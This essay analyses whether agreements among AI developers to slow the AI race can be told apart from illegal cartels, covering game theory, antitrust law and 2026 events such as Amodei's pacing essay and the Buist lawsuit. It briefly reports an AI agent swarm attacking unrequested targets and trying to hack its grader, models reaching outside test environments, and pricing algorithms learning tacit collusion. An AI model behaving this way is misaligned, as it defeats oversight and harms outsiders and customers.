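# Designing AI-enabled coordination that ends races without enabling collusion

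## Why does ending a race look like forming a cartel?

Ending a race looks like forming a cartel because in both cases rivals promise each other to do less of something profitable. A race-ending agreement limits conduct that harms or endangers people outside the agreement, while a cartel limits competition so that its members gain at the expense of customers, suppliers or would-be entrants. Two chemical makers that agree to stop dumping waste in a river have made a race-ending agreement, but they would be forming a cartel if they agreed on a minimum price for solvent.

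A race here means a contest in which each party takes risks it would avoid if it could rely on the others to avoid them too. Arms races between states are the usual example, and many people who work on AI safety see the contest to build more capable AI systems as another. The overlap with cartels became a practical matter in September 2026. Leaders of four AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down together, and within a week some of their paying customers had sued them over it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

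AI-enabled coordination is the use of AI systems to find, negotiate, monitor, arbitrate or enforce agreements. It could make both race-ending agreements and cartels easier to form and maintain.

### The same incentives with different victims

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between pressing on and holding back. In a safety race, pressing on might mean releasing a product without slow and costly tests. In an ordinary market, it might mean cutting prices. The table shows what each rival earns, in arbitrary units, and the effect on outsiders, the people who are affected by the agreement but not party to it. Outsiders have two columns, one for a case where holding back spares them harm and one for a case where it deprives them of low prices.

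| What the rivals do | A earns | B earns | Outsiders, if holding back spares them harm | Outsiders, if holding back costs them low prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both press on | 4 | 4 | −10 | +10 |
| A presses on alone | 8 | 1 | −6 | +6 |
| B presses on alone | 1 | 8 | −6 | +6 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A earns more by pressing on, whatever B does. If B holds back, A earns 8 by pressing on and 6 by holding back. If B presses on, A earns 4 by pressing on and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both press on and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

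Both rivals would therefore welcome an agreement to hold back, and each would be tempted to break it. This follows from the two middle columns, which are identical in the safety case and the price case. Evidence that rivals want a pact, that each fears the other will cheat, or that neither dares to slow down alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases. In Huamani's report, for example, the customers' lawyers cited a statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026 about the competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. The lawyers called it an early sign of collusion, but a cement maker who wanted a price cartel could truthfully complain of the same pressure.

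The members' extra 2 units each come from customers in the price case, but in the safety case they might come from money no longer wasted on a scramble, or from the lower danger to the members themselves. Counting everyone, the move from pressing on to holding back raises the total from −2 to 12 in the safety case and lowers it from 18 to 12 in the price case. Those totals depend on outsider figures invented for this example, and it is hard to say whether anyone can estimate the real ones well enough to use them as a legal test. Real agreements can also affect both kinds of outsider. Delaying a new AI model, for example, could make bystanders safer and leave subscribers with a worse product.

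The field's vocabulary has the same ambiguity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, uses "conflict" for any outcome that could be changed to help someone without hurting anyone. It uses "collusion" for unwanted cooperation, which is generally secretive and harms a third party. Whether an outcome is a conflict therefore depends on whom the analyst includes. If the analyst includes only A and B, "both press on" is a conflict in both versions of the table, since both could do better. If the analyst also includes the customers, it is no longer a conflict in the price version, because holding back would hurt them.

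### What holds an agreement together

An agreement to hold back needs a term that defines holding back precisely enough for the parties to recognise a breach, such as no release before a named test or no sale below a named price. It also needs monitoring, because a member who cheats unnoticed earns 8 instead of 6, and a penalty large enough to remove that gain.

The table shows how large the fine must be. If every breach is fined, a fine above 2 makes holding back the better response to a rival who holds back. A fine above 3 makes holding back better whatever the rival does, provided anyone who presses on must pay it, because a member facing a cheat would otherwise get 4 by pressing on and only 1 by holding back. If monitoring catches only one breach in four, the fine must be four times as large to deter equally well, so the threshold of 2 rises to 8. Good monitoring and heavy penalties can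 therefore substitute for each other, up to a point.

Members of a lawful agreement can write a fine for violations into a contract and go to court to enforce it. Courts will not enforce a cartel's agreement, so its members have to rely on repeated dealing.

Suppose A and B meet repeatedly, and each holds back until the other presses on, then presses on for ever. Let *d* be the value today of one unit in the next round, which is below 1 because people discount the future and the next round may never come. Holding back for ever is worth 6/(1 − *d*). Cheating now is worth 8 at once and 4 in every later round, or 8 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is worth at least as much as cheating whenever *d* is one half or more, so A and B can sustain restraint without a court if they are patient enough and each expects the other to retaliate.

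Slow detection makes an agreement harder to sustain. If a cheat can earn 8 for *k* rounds before the rival notices, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ ½, so *d* must be at least about 0.71 for two rounds and 0.84 for four. Faster monitoring therefore lets less patient rivals keep an agreement going, whether it covers safety tests or solvent prices.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to press on forever, its own best reply is to do the same. And if both know which round is the last, neither can be punished for pressing on in that round, so both will. That removes the threat of retaliation from the round before, and so on back to the first. A race with a finish line is close to this case. Cement makers will meet in the market again next month and the month after, whereas a developer or a state that expects one breakthrough to settle the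 contest may see no later round in which anyone could punish it. In this respect, an agreement to end a race is harder to sustain than a cartel and has more need of outside enforcement.

Hammond and colleagues report evidence that repeated interaction can fail to produce cooperation where people want it and can produce it where they don't. In a 2024 benchmark, 15 language models managed simulated fisheries, pastures and pollution limits, and even the best model avoided collapse in only 54% of cases. When one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more. In the German petrol market, station owners adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The study attributed the rise to algorithms learning to keep prices high. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals sustain high prices by watching and responding to each other without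 any agreement. The models in the benchmark are now old, and neither result is strong evidence of what current systems would do.

### What AI could make cheaper

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, published *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series of proposals for AI tools that would help people reason and coordinate. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, one piece in the series, describes six technologies, most of which correspond quite closely to the parts of an agreement.

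Some of these tools help parties find each other and agree on terms. In matchmaking, which the paper calls background networking, software builds a private profile of what each user wants and searches a registry for possible partners, revealing just enough for each side to judge whether to talk. In facilitation, an AI system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, maps where they agree, proposes a text and revises it after complaints. In negotiation, each party briefs an AI delegate, which bargains through a neutral mediator that can use confidential information from both sides without disclosing it to the other. The paper acknowledges that no design can make honesty each party's best strategy in every case without giving up many good deals.

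Confidential monitoring lets the parties check whether an agreement is being kept. If organisation A wants to prove something to organisation B without showing B its files, the two jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions. The auditor reads A's data, requests whatever seems to be missing and reports to both sides, including on how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes A's data from the auditor's servers. Breaches are penalised through arbitration. An AI adjudicator turns the contract into terms that the parties confirm, gathers evidence when a dispute arises, explains its decision and can release money that the parties deposited in advance. A party can appeal, and for a higher fee it can bring in human auditors or eventually go to court.

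The remaining technology is oversight of institutions. AI systems compare an institution's internal records with its public statements and flag mismatches without disclosing the records. Unlike confidential monitoring, which lets willing parties check each other, this would let citizens check an institution that might prefer not to be checked.

If an auditor of this kind finds breaches in the repeated game after one round, where people needed four, the patience that the agreement requires drops from 0.84 to 0.5. The drop is the same whether the auditor reads safety logs or sales ledgers.

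Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could serve price-fixing, crime rings and even coup plots. It also lists AI companies colluding against the rest of society among the dangers. It still favours building some versions, because it expects competitive pressure to push AI developers to race unless coordination improves, thinks someone will build these tools anyway, and thinks the same tools could help society organise against people who abuse them. It regards the balance of harms and benefits as an open question, but sees little potential for misuse in a few cases, such as facilitation that happens in the open.

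The hope that society will organise against abusers is the weakest of these reasons, given how Forethought itself expects the tools to spread. It expects commercial incentives to drive the adoption of tools for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking, while governments and the broader public lag behind, and it notes that the tools may favour wealthy actors by default. It also observes that small cliques with clear interests already find it easier than large groups to act together. If a handful of firms gets the tools some years before their customers do, the customers' eventual ability to organise offers little reassurance.

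If bargaining tools arrive well before trustworthy auditors, cartels may be able to use them sooner than race-ending agreements can. Sellers who post their prices can watch each other without special technology, whereas developers who promise to run safety tests do so in private. Forethought judged facilitation fairly feasible already, but said that high-stakes negotiation needed security that did not yet exist and that confidential monitoring would be technically difficult.

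Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". To commit is to bind oneself so that breaking a promise becomes impossible or brings a penalty. An AI system might make a confidential inspection acceptable by credibly promising to erase what it has learned, which a person cannot do. But credible promises also help extortionists, since ransomware works better when victims believe that paying will bring their data back.

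### What competition law does about it

The basic American antitrust rule is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual.

Read literally, the section would forbid two people to form a business partnership. A guide by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, uses that example to explain why the Supreme Court long ago confined the Act to *unreasonable* restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two main ways. Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". The FTC names price fixing, bid rigging and market division. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the court rules without considering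 its actual effects or the members' reasons, according to an older FTC speech. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", considering the nature of the agreement, the harm it could do, and whether the members reasonably needed it to achieve some benefit to competition.

A professional code of ethics can protect the public or restrict competition, and in both cases rivals agree on what none of them will do. According to the FTC, associations may adopt reasonable codes that protect the public, and most such codes help consumers. But the agency challenged a society of store planners whose mandatory code stopped members from offering free or discounted design work.

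European law reaches a similar result through different rules. Article 101, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), prohibits agreements between "undertakings" (roughly, businesses) that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a joint slowdown of AI research fits those words rather well. Prohibited agreements are automatically void, but an agreement can be exempted if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions its aims require, and gives its members no chance to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. These conditions do not mention people who never buy the product but would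 suffer if it went wrong, and in a safety race those people may be most of the outsider column.

American firms have had little official help in judging whether an agreement with competitors is legal. The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comments in February 2026 to help them write new ones, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, most respondents opposed an antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

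All of this law binds firms. The Sherman Act defines "person" to include corporations and associations, and *Common Rules on Competition, Taxation and Approximation of Laws* (2023), the part of the EU treaty that contains Article 101, places that article under the heading "Rules applying to undertakings". Governments that agree among themselves face no comparable check. The oil exporters in OPEC openly discuss output as a matter of diplomacy, though companies that did the same would be committing a crime. States that agreed to limit advanced AI could just as easily write terms that keep other countries permanently behind, and those countries would have no competition authority to complain to.

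### The proposed safeguards

Several proposals aim to let race-ending agreements through and stop cartels, and they act on different parts of an agreement.

Narrow verification reveals only whether a member kept a stated term, so rivals can inspect each other's safety work without learning each other's costs, customers or launch dates. A purpose-limited commitment device binds its users in advance but can read and enforce only certain terms, such as a promise to run a test but not a promise to charge a price. Collusion-proof mechanisms are rules under which no group of participants gains by secretly coordinating. Publication lets customers, competitors and officials read the agreement and object to it. Seats for outsiders give some of the people affected a voice or a vote in setting the terms, which in the table would mean including someone from the last two columns. A sunset clause ends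 the agreement on a set date unless the members or a public body renew it, but it also creates a possible last round, in which members have less reason to cooperate.

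## What happened when AI companies tried to agree on pace in 2026?

The leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, but by early December none of the companies had published an agreement limiting anyone's pace. By then customers had sued the companies, the companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with President Trump, and one of the four leaders had started asking for legislation.

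### The letter and the essay

Employees moved first. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They appealed to a government rather than to their employers' rivals, which matters legally because American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together, even for a rule that would restrict competition.

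On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things had since persuaded him that companies must slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack and had tried to hack the system grading its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

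The essay set out three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Leading developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

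The second step is the one that resembles a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions, but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

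Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm it. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would let developers use the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Someone worried about a race would see this as removing the main obstacle to caution, but it would probably concern an antitrust lawyer, because cartels also exist to protect their members' commercial positions.

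### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. Two days later, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety but said OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

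David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former "AI czar", opposed a waiver. He had been arguing with Amodei since the summer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that it would handicap the United States against China. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he responded to the September essay by saying the companies should slow down but ask for nothing in return. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, summarised the point as the companies not needing Washington's permission. Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes, rather than through a system of official approvals.

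This argument is better than its tone suggests. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, and liability could give it a reason to. In the example of rivals A and B, suppose courts make each firm pay for the harm it does to outsiders. If B holds back, A earns 6 by holding back too but only 2 by pressing on (8 minus 6 in damages). If B presses on, A earns 1 by holding back but loses 1 by pressing on (4 minus 5 in damages, its half of the total harm). Holding back is now better for A whatever B does. The firms need no agreement, so collusion isn't an issue. With these invented numbers, this holds as long as courts make firms pay for more than 60% of the harm.

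Liability works less well where nobody can trace the harm to its source, or where the harm exceeds what a company could pay. No award of damages would cover the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose. The warning appeared in the company's leaked share prospectus, as reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

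In its other replies, the administration questioned the motives of those calling for regulation. Trump rejected their calls and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the latest demands for reform.

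### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports their allegation that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by making a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors, to slow improvements to their competing products. The consumers are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages, which are three times whatever loss they can prove.

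The plaintiffs' evidence consists of press reports and executives' public statements. They cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, although antitrust plaintiffs often depend on a leaked email or a confession from a cartel member. They write that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as the acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies understood the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

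If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a strong incentive not to discuss safety agreements in public. An executive who publicly proposes one and admits that it may need legal permission gives plaintiffs most of what they need for a complaint, while the same proposal made privately gives them nothing. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, but their own use of the waiver request makes asking look risky.

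The plaintiffs also do not allege in the complaint that the safety concerns are fake. The companies' sincerity would not help them if a court treated the alleged agreement as illegal per se, like price fixing, but under the rule of reason they could at least try to justify it. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, also argues from safety, saying that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

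The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court has required antitrust complaints to include facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Four executives who say that slower would be better may each have reached that view separately. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is harder for the companies to explain as coincidence, but joint work on safety tests would not amount to an agreement on speed. None of the four executives' quoted statements named a pace that anyone promised to keep.

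The timing of the suit also makes the claim for damages look weak. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, when subscribers probably couldn't yet point to a model that was late or worse than it should have been. The request for an injunction may be stronger, because it requires only a threatened loss. No judge had considered any of these points when Stan described the filing on 20 September.

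### The White House Accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, all four companies that it names signed a document together at the White House. The other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, were Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Trump himself. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.)

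*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. A company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most capable ones, should monitor their abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. The provision about breaking into systems clearly came from recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside their test environments.

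None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had since agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month.

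The accord is weak as a race-ending agreement because each company arranges its own inspection and risks only its reputation if it fails. The companies also promise to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, which could raise antitrust concerns. A president's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise prices by showing that government officials had known of it or tacitly approved it. If the companies moved from discussing how to test a model to discussing when to release it, they would be as exposed to antitrust liability as they were before the accord.

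AI companies kept seeking protection from antitrust liability, and by early October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). The administration's term dismisses the bid as an attempt to build a barrier that keeps competitors away from established firms. The exemption would also be much broader than the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had described a few weeks earlier.

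### Whom a slowdown would protect

The suspicion behind "moat-digging" was common on both the right and the left. The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative site, published *Against AI Regulatory Capture* on the day of the lawsuit, with a line telling companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". But they proposed a way to structure safety talks between the companies until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

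In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives the fullest version of the charge. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. It had just had two profitable quarters, was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. He also argues that the company would revise the proposals as soon as they got in its way. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent without government backing. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively, as its former chair Lina Khan had urged.

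The timing is awkward for Anthropic, but companies can gain from a race-ending agreement as well as from a cartel, so a gain to the members isn't evidence of a cartel. Karpf's description of the plan as self-regulation fits only part of it, since Amodei asked governments to impose outside evaluators on every leading developer. Terms that would keep new competitors out are better evidence of a cartel. Sacks offered an example on 17 October, when he attacked a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.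 A fixed threshold does catch smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, but raising it as frontier models use more computation would address that problem.

Critics have raised a related objection to Project Glasswing, which they say is a closed consortium. Through the project, Anthropic gave organisations it selected early access to a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. A firm that was left out had to wait for protection that its competitors might already have. There was a real safety reason to limit membership, because the same skill helps attackers. But a group of incumbents would also want to limit membership, and could give the same reason.

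### What the antitrust experts thought

On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published the answers of a panel of antitrust experts. It had asked them how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which was almost exactly the question in dispute. The experts were offered two options. The first was that existing principles can already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a plain restraint on competition. The second was that such agreements are risky whatever the motive, so companies need an exemption or guidance.

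Most respondents preferred guidance to an exemption, and several mentioned business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another admitted that the lack of an exemption might deter companies from useful cooperation but saw little reason to complicate the law with special cases. A third thought the companies had shown they could not be relied on to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance.

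The sharpest disagreement was about whether safety should count at all in antitrust analysis. One respondent objected to the first option because it invites agencies and courts to weigh a loss of competition against a different kind of benefit. The Supreme Court arguably ruled that out in 1978, when it rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that banned competitive bidding. On this view, if judges accept safety as a defence, they will soon be asked to accept many other social goals. If that is right, an antitrust court may not consider the companies' best argument, and other respondents seem too confident that ordinary antitrust analysis can cope.

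Guidance would also help less than its supporters hope. It would have to come from an administration that had just ridiculed the companies' request, and one expert who favoured it doubted that today's agencies would do the job well. A review letter also doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so the subscribers in *Buist* could have brought the same case even if the Department of Justice had approved every meeting in advance.

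### Slowing down alone

The companies mainly argue that none of them can slow down alone. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, one market leader has written that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare's contributor argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages such cooperation even where the law might allow it.

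Anthropic then tried a small slowdown on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used its model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

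That estimate supports the companies and counts against the advice of Sacks, who had told them to do exactly this. But the estimate comes from a model. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research during the delay, so a stricter pause might have gained more time. Still, a company that gives up six weeks to gain two or three days has little reason to do it again unless others join.

Amodei's long-held hope for a "Race to the Top", in which one careful company gets the rest to follow, is an argument on the other side. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few of these conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. This seems believable for outside evaluators or published risk reports, which recruits and customers can reward without giving up much. Delaying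 a model is different, because customers who want the best model can buy it elsewhere.

In the November essay, Amodei asked for a statute instead of a waiver. The law he proposed had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A statute would avoid most of the trouble in *Buist*, because companies that obey a speed limit set by Congress have not made an agreement with each other, but it would not address the complaint that incumbents were writing the rules.

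Politics had also shifted, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton still expected that a bill could get a chilly response from the White House (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the new plan "regulatory capture".

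## Can harm to outsiders tell a safety pact from a cartel?

Harm to outsiders can in principle distinguish a safety pact from a cartel, but only if we know roughly how much harm the agreement prevents, which is usually the hardest number to get. The proposed distinction, which comes from economics, is that a safety pact corrects an externality while a cartel extracts rent. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as factory smoke drifting over the neighbours. Rent is income above what a party could earn under competition.

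Some antitrust lawyers already reason this way. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, urged the American agencies to permit joint work on AI safeguards, partly because it can "internalize harms" that firms would otherwise impose on third parties. He would withdraw that permission if firms used safety as a pretext for a cartel.

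### Adding up the effects

One way to distinguish a safety pact from a cartel is to estimate the agreement's net benefit to outsiders, which is the harm it averts minus the harm from higher prices, lost innovation and blocked entry.

Suppose several AI developers agree to a pause that averts expected harm of 50, in arbitrary units. Their users lose 12 from higher prices and 3 from delayed improvements. The pause also shuts out an entrant that would have been worth 10 to its owners and customers. Now suppose the pause averts harm of only 5 and everything else stays the same.

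| | Pause averts much harm | Pause averts little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | +50 | +5 |
| Higher prices | −12 | −12 |
| Lost innovation | −3 | −3 |
| Blocked entry | −10 | −10 |
| **Total for outsiders** | **+25** | **−20** |
| Members' extra profit | 12 | 12 |

The verdict flips, but the members earn the same extra 12 either way, because that money comes from the higher prices.

An economist who counts everyone's gains equally would add the members' 12 to both totals, making them 37 and −8. That doesn't change either verdict in this example, but it lowers the minimum harm a pause must avert to be worthwhile from 25 to 13. A pause that averts harm of 20 is therefore worthwhile only if the members' gains count, and better evidence about the danger would not settle whether they should.

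### Estimating the harm

Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. If an accident would cause 5,000 units of harm, a pause that lowers its probability by one percentage point averts 50 units, and a pause that lowers it by a tenth of a point averts 5. Outsiders benefit only if the pause lowers the probability by more than half a point. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than half a point.

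Experience would not resolve the disagreement quickly. Suppose that without the pause the chance of an accident in a given year is either 1% or 0.1%. A year without an accident is then either 99% or 99.9% likely, so observing one provides almost no evidence about which estimate is right. A judge could still decide under uncertainty. If the two columns of the table were the only possibilities, allowing the pause would be better for outsiders on average whenever the judge thought the first column at least 44% likely. But the judge would need a basis for that estimate. The expert who opposed such weighing in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey also thought the competition agencies lacked the expertise to do it.

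Very large harms cause a different problem. If the accident would do 5 million in harm instead of 5,000, the pause would only have to lower the accident's probability by one in 200,000 to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure a change that small, so members can justify almost any restriction by describing a bad enough catastrophe. The catastrophe may be real, but the calculation gives outsiders the least protection from rent-seeking when the stakes are highest.

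A pause may also only delay harm. If the developers do no useful safety work during it, the same accident may happen later, and most of the 50 disappears.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

One agreement can also do both. The pause in the table's first column corrects an externality worth 50 and extracts rent of 12.

The standard account of how these motives combine is Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed federal regulations, had expected businesses to oppose the costly ones. He was surprised that some firms feared he would succeed in getting rid of those rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer.

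Yandle was writing about government regulation, but the pattern fits private agreements just as well. It also explains why arguments about motive settle so little, since neither the bootleggers' profits nor the Baptists' sincerity shows whether the law reduces drinking. In the AI dispute, the same company, or even the same executive, may play both roles, believing that a slowdown would save lives and also expecting to profit from it.

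### The engineers' safety defence

American courts have mostly avoided these calculations. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered the society's 1964 code of ethics. The code forbade engineers to give clients any price information that would allow comparisons before they had chosen an engineer. Clients were supposed to choose on background and reputation, then negotiate a fee. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

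The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid too low and then do inferior work, endangering the public. The trial court rejected this defence without determining whether competition had led to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to. The justices held that under the rule of reason, courts consider a restraint's effect on competition, not whether competition is good for the public, and that anyone who thinks an industry would be better off without competition should ask Congress for an exemption. The Court also feared that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute, since cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other goods can kill people if they are badly made.

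Applying the Court's rule removes the first row of the table. Both versions of the pause then score −25, so the scores no longer distinguish a pact that prevents a disaster from one that prevents very little.

There is an argument for limiting the decision. The Court reasoned that competition improves safety as well as price, because buyers can choose among offers. That makes sense for a client who wants a sound bridge, but less sense for people who buy nothing from an AI company and would suffer if its model caused a disaster. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might therefore be more charitable towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test. But most people who cross a bridge did not choose its engineer either, and the Court rejected the defence even though it had mentioned harm to "the public at large".

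A better way to tell them apart may be by how the agreement was supposed to make people safer. The justices pointed out that the engineers' argument worked only if the code kept fees up, so the higher fees were the means of producing safety. In a pause, safety would come from the tests and repairs developers carry out in the extra time, and higher prices would be a side effect. The Court also noted that lower courts had upheld some marketing restraints related to product safety, but only ones with no anticompetitive effect, a condition that a pause would rarely meet.

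### Two agreements that kept cars dirtier

In two other disputes, one American and one European, the authorities accused carmakers of holding back a technology that would have protected outsiders from pollution.

In the 1960s the American government encouraged carmakers to cooperate on pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming they had used this cooperation to delay the controls. Time reported that one device, which fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine, cost the buyer $5 to $10. The department said the companies could have installed it a year earlier. They denied any wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work the government wanted.

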